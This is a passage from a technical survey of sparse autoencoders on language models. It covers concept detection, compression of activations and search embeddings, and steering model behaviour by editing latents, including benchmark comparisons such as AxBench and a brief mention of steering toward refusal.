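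One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary latents mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the turn-averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less specific. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% using ordinary ones.

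Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the output of SAEs still takes expert work to interpret, and instead offers a tool that turns activations directly into text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2* in response to a surge of research that used SAEs to study model behaviour. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active per token, for finding latents connected with a behavioural trait.

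### With 100 labels, and with none

Suppose a user wants to detect sarcasm in customer messages and has 50 sarcastic and 50 sincere examples. The evidence favours starting with a regularised logistic regression on a language model's activations and comparing it with asking a language model to classify the messages. Trying dozens of SAE probes as well is likely to waste effort, because 100 examples cannot reliably identify the best one. Good methods often differ in AUC by less than the standard error of the estimate. For a probe with a true AUC of 0.85, that error is about 0.04 with 100 held-out predictions and about 0.09 with a validation set of 20.

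The SAE is still useful as a check on the data. The user can list the latents that differ most between the two groups and look for suspicious ones, such as a latent for exclamation marks. Some will be on the list by chance, so the user needs to test each suspicion on new messages. A latent unrelated to sarcasm that fires on five of the 100 messages has about a 3% chance of firing only on sarcastic ones, so among 1,000 such latents about 28 would look like perfect evidence.

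If the user has no labels, only 5,000 replies from an old version of a chatbot and 5,000 from a new one, and wants to know what changed, an SAE with 65,536 latents can rank the differences. For a latent that fires in 5% of replies from both versions, chance typically produces a difference of 0.4 percentage points. The largest chance difference among 65,536 such latents would be about 2 points, so anything well above that is worth investigating. The user should read the replies on which the latent fires, write a new description, and have a person or a language model check it on replies not used in the search. Asking a language model to compare samples of the replies directly is also useful, since it may find broad changes that no single latent captures. Once a difference is confirmed, the user can label 100 examples of the concept and train an ordinary probe.

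## How well do sparse autoencoders compress activations and embeddings?

Compression is a less demanding use of an SAE than detection or discovery, because nobody has to understand the latents. Peng and colleagues explain that an ordinary autoencoder compresses by having fewer dimensions than its input, whereas an SAE can have many more as long as few entries are nonzero. The code lists only the active latents, so a vector with 73,728 entries can take less space than the 2,304 numbers it describes.

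### Counting the bits

For each active latent, the code records its position in the dictionary and its strength. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), which compresses the vectors that one model sends to another, gives the size per token as

$$k\,(b_{\text{index}} + b_{\text{value}}),$$

where $k$ is the number of active latents. With 17 bits per position and 16 per strength, the 160 active latents in the first section's Gemma-2-2B example take 5,280 bits, about a seventh of the activation's 36,864. The code would stay shorter than the activation up to 1,117 active latents.

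The code could be even shorter, because the order of the latents carries no information. There are about $2^{1641}$ ways to choose 160 latents from 73,728, so the positions need only 10.3 bits each. But the sevenfold saving is partly due to the 16-bit format. If the activation and the latents' strengths are both stored at 8 bits per number, the ratio falls to 4.6, because rounding shortens the strengths but not the positions. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares the two at 7 bits per number for GPT-2 and gets 1,405 bits per token for the SAE against 5,376 for the activation, a ratio of 3.8.

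The compression loses some information. The SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained at this L0 had an explained variance of 0.85 at layer 12 and 0.89 at layer 19. Its 340 million encoder and decoder weights also take up about 680 megabytes at 16 bits each. Since each token saves about 3.9 kilobytes, the total saving exceeds the size of the weights only after roughly 172,000 tokens.

### Quantisation and principal components

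The usual way to compress activations is *quantisation*, which rounds each number to one of a few levels. At eight bits per number, an activation takes 18,432 bits, 3.5 times the size of the SAE's code, but the error can be below 0.01% of the variance.

The SAE's 5,280 bits allow 2.3 bits for each number in the activation, enough to store it as one of four levels. One could subtract the average activation, rotate the result at random, store its length and round each coordinate to one of four levels. After a random rotation, the coordinates of a vector this long closely follow a bell curve, and the best four levels for a bell curve leave 11.8% of the variance unexplained. This method therefore gives an explained variance of 0.88 and takes 4,624 bits, fewer than the SAE's code. It needs no trained dictionary, yet it is more accurate than the SAE at layer 12 and almost as accurate at layer 19.

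Storing the latents in fewer bits makes the SAE competitive again. With 10.3 bits for each stored latent's position and 8 for its strength, the SAE's code takes about 2,900 bits. Quantisation at one bit per number takes 2,320 bits but explains only 64% of the variance.

These calculations consider only variance, and a model may tolerate one kind of error better than the other. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested activations at 8 bits down to 2 and found a transition at 3 bits in induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A two-bit code could therefore do more harm than its explained variance suggests.

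Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance. It uses the same directions for every token, so it doesn't need to store their positions, and 5,280 bits would hold 330 components at 16 bits each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared SAEs with PCA at 64 coefficients and found that the SAEs reconstructed activations better. But the SAEs would need more bits, because they must also store which latents are active. For Gemma-2-2B, the paper's SAE would take 1,920 bits for 64 latents, compared with 1,024 for 64 PCA components.

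### When 99.96% leaves out a third

Delisle and Tan also show how misleading explained variance can be. Many language models have *massive activations*, enormous values at a few coordinates and tokens. In the ten models they studied, these made a single direction responsible for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is that direction's share, the unexplained fraction of the total is

$$e_{\text{total}} = w\, e_{\text{first}} + (1 - w)\, e_{\text{rest}}.$$

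An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, which leaves a total error of $e_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,e_{\text{rest}}$, where $w$ is that direction's share of the variance and $e_{\text{rest}}$ is the fraction of the remaining variance that the SAE misses. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction's share was 78%, so the error on the rest was about 4.6 times the reported total error. Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. This cut the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

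Sparse autoencoders also learn redundant latents for the dominant direction. If $p$ is that direction and $q$ is orthogonal to it, two latents with decoder vectors $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$ can together reproduce $p$ exactly, as a single latent along $p$ would. Both solutions have the same TopK loss as long as the extra latent fits within the limit on active latents, so different runs learn different combinations. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

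A simple fix is to store the dominant component separately, as one extra number per token, and train the SAE on the rest. With the same number of active latents, this cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by at most 5% on the other models tested.

### Putting the reconstruction back

The model should still be able to use a compressed activation. A direct test is how much prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. For the smaller Gemma Scope SAE in the first section, the loss rose by 0.11, so the model gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average (a geometric mean). Even a very large SAE did not avoid this damage in 2024. With reconstructions from Gao and colleagues' SAE of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

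Part of the trouble is that squared error treats all directions alike, whereas later layers depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. *End-to-end* training corrects for this by also penalising changes in the model's predictions, but it is expensive because every step has to run the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way and switched to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

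$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

Here KL measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, and $\alpha$ rescales it in each batch to match the squared error. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, though not with only 20 active latents. Fine-tuning the language model around a fixed SAE gives a similar gain.

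The gains from the methods Karvonen tried didn't add up when combined, which suggests that the methods all correct the same error. That error also seems to be simple, since a rank-2 adapter, which can adjust the SAE's output in only two directions, achieved more than half of the improvement.

Other evidence suggests that the residual error is not just noise. Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of it. Uniform shrinkage, for example, would have this effect, since the error would be a fixed fraction of the activation. But anyone decompressing the code has only the latents, so they may be unable to correct an error that is predictable from the original activation.

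A reconstruction can also preserve information in a form that the model cannot use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs so that linear classifiers refitted to the reconstruction work about as well as classifiers fitted to the original. It warns that the model's later layers, which stay fixed, may still be unable to use the reconstruction.

### Embeddings for search

An *embedding* is a single vector that represents a whole text or image. A search engine may store millions of them and compare each query with all of them, so here compression is often the main goal. The standard method is the *Matryoshka embedding*, whose training makes its first 8, 16 or 32 numbers usable on their own, so that users can cut off the rest. (Matryoshka SAEs borrow the idea of nesting.)

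Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, proposed Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), which trains a TopK SAE on embeddings from a frozen model. In addition to the reconstruction loss, CSR has a *contrastive* loss that pushes the codes of different items apart, because search depends on distinguishing them. On the text model NV-Embed-V2, they reduced each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 32 active latents, or from 65,536 bits to 960. Average accuracy on three classification tasks fell only from 88.5 to 86.5, but the average retrieval score fell from 61.5 to 55.6. An SAE without the contrastive loss scored 83.6 on classification and 50.1 on retrieval.

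*CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of active latents to two. At that level, up to 90% of CSR's latents were dead, because only the selected latents receive a training signal. CSRv2 starts with 64 active latents and gradually lowers the number. It also uses labelled pairs for the contrastive loss and fine-tunes the embedding model. About 20% of its latents were dead.

Both studies compare sparse and Matryoshka embeddings with the same number of active dimensions. This favours the sparse codes, because it leaves out the bits needed to record which latents are active. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, each active latent takes 30 bits, 14 for its position and 16 for its value, which is almost as many as two 16-bit Matryoshka numbers. The table pairs sparse and Matryoshka codes of similar size and gives Guo and colleagues' average scores for them on six types of text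 task. The uncompressed e5-Mistral-7B embedding scored 70.0.

| Active latents | Size in bits | CSR | CSRv2 | Matryoshka numbers | Size in bits | Matryoshka score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 44.2 | 58.3 | 4 | 64 | 40.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 8 | 128 | 47.1 |
| 16 | 480 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 32 | 512 | 56.4 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 128 | 2,048 | 65.7 |
| 256 | 7,680 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 512 | 8,192 | 67.3 |

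The sparse codes perform better at every size, but only slightly better at 2,000 bits. Some of their advantage may come from differences in training, since the Matryoshka model was trained on a mixture of about a million text pairs, while CSR and CSRv2 were trained separately on each type of task.

Matryoshka embeddings also do much better when they keep more numbers at lower precision. At 128 bits, eight 16-bit numbers scored 49.0 on classification, while 128 one-bit numbers scored 72.5, close to the 73.1 scored by four CSRv2 latents with 16-bit strengths. CSRv2 was slightly worse on clustering (42.5 against 44.4) but far better on retrieval (38.2 against 29.2). Guo and colleagues' own comparison at fixed memory counts only the latents' strengths. It lists 64 active latents at one bit each as 64 bits, although storing their positions would take another 896 bits.

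Sparse codes can also be faster to search, because a comparison involves only the nonzero entries. With a million stored texts, a query took 0.23 milliseconds with two active CSRv2 latents, 1.40 with two Matryoshka dimensions and 68.5 with a full-length embedding. At 64 active dimensions the times were much closer, 3.2 milliseconds for CSRv2 and 4.0 for Matryoshka.

Recommendation systems also need compact embeddings. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) trained sparse embeddings directly on users' behaviour and made them 10 times smaller with no loss of accuracy, or 100 times smaller with a 2.5% loss. In *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), an SAE reconstructed an existing recommender's user embeddings from 32 active latents and kept 95% of the recommender's recall. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold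 Item Recommendation* (2026) cites a live test of the method on a production system with around 100 million items.

### Latents as search terms

A sparse code can also work like a list of keywords. Traditional search engines keep an *inverted index*, which lists the documents containing each word, and rank results with a formula such as BM25, which gives rare words more weight. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) replaced the words with SAE latents, but its results were substantially worse than those of the original embeddings, according to *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

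Clavié and colleagues instead trained SAEs on the activations of individual tokens in search models, with 16 active latents per token. They added up each latent's activity over a document and applied BM25, a ranking formula normally used for keyword search. On 15 standard datasets, this raised Contriever's average score from 0.415 to 0.474. The score of Nomic, a stronger model, barely changed (0.521 to 0.526), and that of a third model, which already compares texts token by token, fell from 0.547 to 0.500.

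The gain was largest on LIMIT, a test designed to expose the limits of single-vector embeddings. Contriever's top 20 results included 2.7% of the relevant documents without latents and 51% with them. Keyword search found 95%. Since the latents come from token activations, they can keep details that Contriever loses when it merges the tokens into one vector. But they don't necessarily save space. A 200-token document could activate as many as 3,200 different latents, and the study did not examine index size closely.

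*Compact and Efficient Indexes for Learned Sparse Retrieval* (2026) points out that when models are trained to produce sparse codes, their terms do not follow the frequency pattern of natural language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. This is a practical obstacle because classical indexes rely on that pattern. Clavié and colleagues found that SAE latents follow it more closely, which may be why BM25 worked without special training.

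### Are the shortest codes the most readable?

In principle, good compression can work against interpretability. Suppose texts contain three concepts on average, each with a perpendicular direction of strength 1, and an SAE may use two latents per text. If each latent represents one concept, the average squared error is at least 1. But if two of the concepts always occur together, one latent for the pair and another for the third concept leave no error. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that requiring latents to be more monosemantic never reduces the number of active latents needed for a given error, and increases it when the best code mixes concepts. The size of the increase depends on how often concepts occur together, and it can be zero.

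This loss is hard to measure in language models. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should meet and found that no widely used measure clearly met them. Automated interpretability scores did worse than much simpler measures. Karvonen's fine-tuning improved predictions but had mixed effects on tests of latent quality, which shows that fidelity can improve without a consistent gain in interpretability.

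Guo and colleagues report an apparent exception. When CSRv2 was trained on film reviews with two latents active at a time, each latent matched positive or negative sentiment, while with 64 active, some responded to words such as "I" or "today". But CSRv2 learns from labels, which for film reviews are positive and negative, so training does little to make two latents represent anything else.

They also tested what very short codes leave out, using requests to a bank that fall into 77 types. A classifier identified the exact type from two active latents only 17% of the time. When they grouped the types into eight broad categories, such as card management, it identified the correct category 88% of the time.

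## Can a model's behaviour be changed by editing its features as it runs?

In 2024, Anthropic researchers increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in its answers. This kind of steering needs no training, and whoever runs the model can switch it off at any time. It clearly works for some latents, but it is less clear how many, or when steering is better than prompting the model for the same behaviour.

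### Clamping a latent or adding its direction

To steer with latent $i$, one encodes the activation $x$ at every token, sets the latent to a chosen value $c$, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error. As the first section showed, everything else cancels out. If the latent's original value was $z_i$, the activation becomes

$$x + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

*Clamping* fixes latent $i$ at a value $c$, so that it contributes the same amount at every token. A simpler method skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the latent's decoder vector $d_i$ to the activation $x$, giving $x + c\,d_i$. If $c$ is 10 and the latent is off, both methods add $10\,d_i$. If the latent is already at 4, clamping adds only $6\,d_i$. Clamping a latent to zero switches it off and changes only the tokens where it was active.

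Adding back the error matters because the model would otherwise run on the SAE's reconstruction, which makes its predictions worse even when no latent is edited. The choice of $c$ matters even more, and researchers often set it to a multiple of the latent's highest activity on ordinary text. A multiple that is too small has no visible effect, while one that is too large makes the model repeat itself or stop making sense.

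### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of finding a direction. It tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

Methods that learn from examples got 144 texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts containing the concept, and the other 72 were the Gemma model's ordinary answers. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

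In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept. Some of these texts were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in another sense, as a text about a river bank would for a concept about money. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

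$$\frac{3}{\frac1C + \frac1I + \frac1F},$$

which counts as 0 if any of the ratings is 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best one and applied it to five others. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
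| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

An answer rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency scores 1.5. The average would be 0.165 if 11% of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Prompting scores rose with model size, from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while SAE steering scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept, and larger models follow such requests better.

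The gap between SAEs and difference-in-means is much smaller. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win, and on only 52% at the later layer of Gemma-2-9B. Both methods add a single direction to the activation. So does ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, but it trains that direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce texts containing it. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, so a single direction can steer far better than the SAE's decoder vectors did.

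Bad descriptions considerably lowered the SAEs' detection scores. Each concept was the description of a particular latent, and using that latent as the detector gave an average AUC of 0.695. Choosing a latent with the labelled examples instead raised the average to 0.917, so for many concepts the dictionary contained a much better detector than the latent that carried the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

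The data may also inflate the trained detectors' scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote every training text with the concept, and Gemma wrote every one without it, so a classifier could partly learn to tell which model wrote a text. The confusing test texts reduce this problem somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Still, a detector using only word counts scored 0.914, which suggests that much of the test required little understanding of the concept.

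### Why a good detector can steer badly

Using labels to choose latents greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The contrast was sharper for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents a concept of strength $s$ along $(1,1)$ and an unrelated property of strength $n$ along $(0,1)$. The activation is then $(s,\, s+n)$. The direction $(1,0)$ is a perfect detector, because it reads off $s$ whatever $n$ is. But adding it to the activation gives

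$$(s+1,\; s+n) = (s+1)\,(1,1) + (n-1)\,(0,1),$$

which raises the concept by 1 and lowers the unrelated property by 1. The right direction to add is $(1,1)$, which is a worse detector because it also responds to $n$. Difference-in-means finds $(1,1)$ here, provided that the unrelated property is equally strong on average in texts with and without the concept.

Each SAE latent has an encoder vector, which detects a concept, and a separate decoder vector, which is used for steering. Choosing a latent by how well it detects a concept tests only the encoder vector. The decoder vector may still contain other concepts through merging or hedging, or the later layers may make little use of it.

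Wu and colleagues also compared the two ways of steering. Clamping scored 0.088, while adding the decoder vector scored 0.165. This is surprising because the two methods should make the same edit wherever the latent is off, which is most of the time. A possible reason is that the paper's formula computes $z_i$ from the encoder weights without the offset or the JumpReLU threshold, so $z_i$ is generally nonzero even when the latent is off. If the code does the same, this version of clamping makes a different edit from adding the vector at nearly every token. The result is therefore weak evidence against clamping as other researchers use it.

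### Latents that respond to the input and latents that drive the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by the texts that activate it, but some latents mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output.

To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues work out which tokens a latent's decoder vector promotes. They pass the vector through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, as if it were the last layer's activation, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. This shortcut is known as the *logit lens*. Each latent then gets two scores:

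- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among those 20.
- The *output score* measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model predict any of them. The researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and compute $(1 - r/V)\,p$. The score is the increase in this quantity.

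A latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It fired on the word "primary", but strengthening it never made the model write about primaries. At high strength, the model instead repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

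Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. The few latents that scored high on both often promoted a word that tends to follow the expected one, such as "lenses" for a latent about "contact".

Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the 20 expected tokens. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those tokens. A rerun of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B is more informative, since a language model judges the text against a description of the concept.

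| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of that gain was present before filtering. In their rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They attribute the higher unfiltered score to different instructions or to instability in the judge, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini.

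A difference in how the scores are averaged may also have contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency. Both answers score 0 in AxBench. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Because the harmonic mean is concave, averaging first can raise the score but never lower it.

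The filtered SAE score also covers only the concepts whose latents pass the filter, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500. In the sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents, so the latent for a concept someone needs may be among those removed. However, filtering has the advantage of needing only one extra run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

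Steering may also work better with several latents than with only the best one for a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is consistently suboptimal for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. If feature splitting has divided a concept among several latents, adding some of these neighbours can therefore improve steering.

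### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its AxBench steering score for 100 randomly chosen latents.

The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This statistic, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with $\tau = 0.54$ at about 50 active latents per token. At 520 and 820 active latents, it was slightly negative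 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. For each latent, they measured how much amplifying it changes

$$C_k = -\frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j,$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the model's $k$ most likely next tokens. They used $k = 1$, so a latent stands out if it makes the model much more or much less sure of its top choice. Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255.

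After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. An SAE with easily described latents was therefore no more likely than any other to contain latents that were good for steering.

The new selection rule should be treated with some caution. It beat the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but for Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B it scored only 0.143, against 0.389 for the output score. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which favours lucky results. The rule also measures how much the model's confidence changes without checking whether the change is related to the concept.

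The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether the easily described latents within one SAE steer better than the others. Each steering score is also based on only 100 latents and a handful of instructions, so noise would weaken any correlation. Someone choosing an SAE is still better off measuring steering directly, because the interpretability score is a poor substitute.

### A rebuttal with human labels

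If automatic descriptions were a large part of the problem, better labels should help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took their labels from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their own posts. The forums covered subjects from cooking to law.

Their method treats each latent as a detector for each tag. A latent predicts the tag if it fires on more than a share $\tau$ of the tokens in a post. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the match score is

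$$\max_\tau \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. This is an ordinary $F_1$ score except for the weight $w$, which makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. The researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts each false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

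Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping latents at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the selected latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher. When they ran 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions through the same setup, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the setup does not explain the selected latents' higher scores.

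In one example, with an alcohol latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2. In another, with a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

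The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score comes from AxBench, and the researchers did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts seem easier. Prompting also scored higher with Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia descriptions, perhaps because "baseball" is a simpler request than a long, automatically generated description. LoRA might have scored higher too. AxBench also used different layers, 20 and 31.

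The two studies also differ in how they select what to test. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and all the tags and keep the 50 pairs that fit best. Their result shows that some of an SAE's latents steer well towards a known topic, but someone who needs a specific topic may find no latent that matches it well.

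Jørgensen and Hansen also cite tuning as a difference, writing that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, whereas they tuned each latent separately. This contradicts the AxBench paper, in which Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept and every method. Arad and colleagues also tuned each concept separately when they reran the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for tuning. They used 15 instructions to choose among 20 strengths in each round of cross-validation, while AxBench used five to choose among 14.

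The rebuttal's most convincing evidence is its comparison of steering and prompting on the same tags. Steering came close to prompting when answers were judged only on whether the concept appeared, but it was far behind when Neuronpedia's descriptions were used instead. The tags therefore mostly named what the latents produce. The researchers set the method's parameters using layer 32 and seven of the forums, and it also worked on layer 17 and the other four forums. They failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

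Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to how well it steers. The matching method may explain the difference, because it requires a latent to fire on a large share of a post's tokens. This favours latents that follow a topic through a whole text over those that respond to one word, such as the "primary" latent. Topic latents may be more likely to influence what the model writes next.

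### Side effects

Every steering method in AxBench made answers less relevant to the instruction as its strength increased. More specific side effects are harder to see, but in Mueller and colleagues' controlled sentences they totalled three or four times the intended effect for a typical latent.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds of side effect for 300 latents in each of four models. One is inconsistency between texts. If $\Delta_n$ is the change that steering makes to the model's scores for all possible next tokens in text $n$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $N$ texts, then

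$$\text{stability} = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\cos(\Delta_n, \bar\Delta)\big|.$$

This measure is 1 if steering pushes the predictions along the same line in every text. The other kind of change, *collateral* change, is measured as the number of latents in a later layer whose activity shifts noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

A simple approximation shows where collateral change comes from. If $g_j$ is the direction in which later latent $j$ is most sensitive, adding $\alpha d_i$ changes that latent by about

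$$\alpha\, g_j \cdot d_i.$$

A decoder vector that overlaps with many of these sensitive directions will disturb many latents, however cleanly latent $i$ itself responds to one concept.

Duan tried to predict side effects from properties measurable without steering, such as how close a decoder vector is to its neighbours, how often latents fire together and how strongly the vector directly affects the output. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of disturbed latents was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. The most useful property differed between models.

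These predictions could give people limited help in choosing latents. Duan used new texts to compare the latents with the best predictions against those with the worst. In Llama-3.1-8B, the better group caused 26% less collateral change for the same effect, but its stability was not significantly higher (0.220 against 0.212). In Pythia-70M, only stability clearly improved. In GPT-2, both measures improved, though the evidence on collateral change was weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, collateral change fell slightly and stability did not improve.

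A stability of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so in Llama and Gemma, adding the same decoder vector had very different effects in different texts. But Duan added only one unit of the vector, at the last token, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in Gemma-2-9B to values between 100 and 575 at every token. Side effects could be quite different at those strengths, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral change had already faded at two units.

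### Making a model refuse

Safety applications are a demanding test of steering because the edit stays active while the model does ordinary work. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) amplified latents connected with refusing harmful requests. This made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers but, as Duan notes, also degraded unrelated capabilities.

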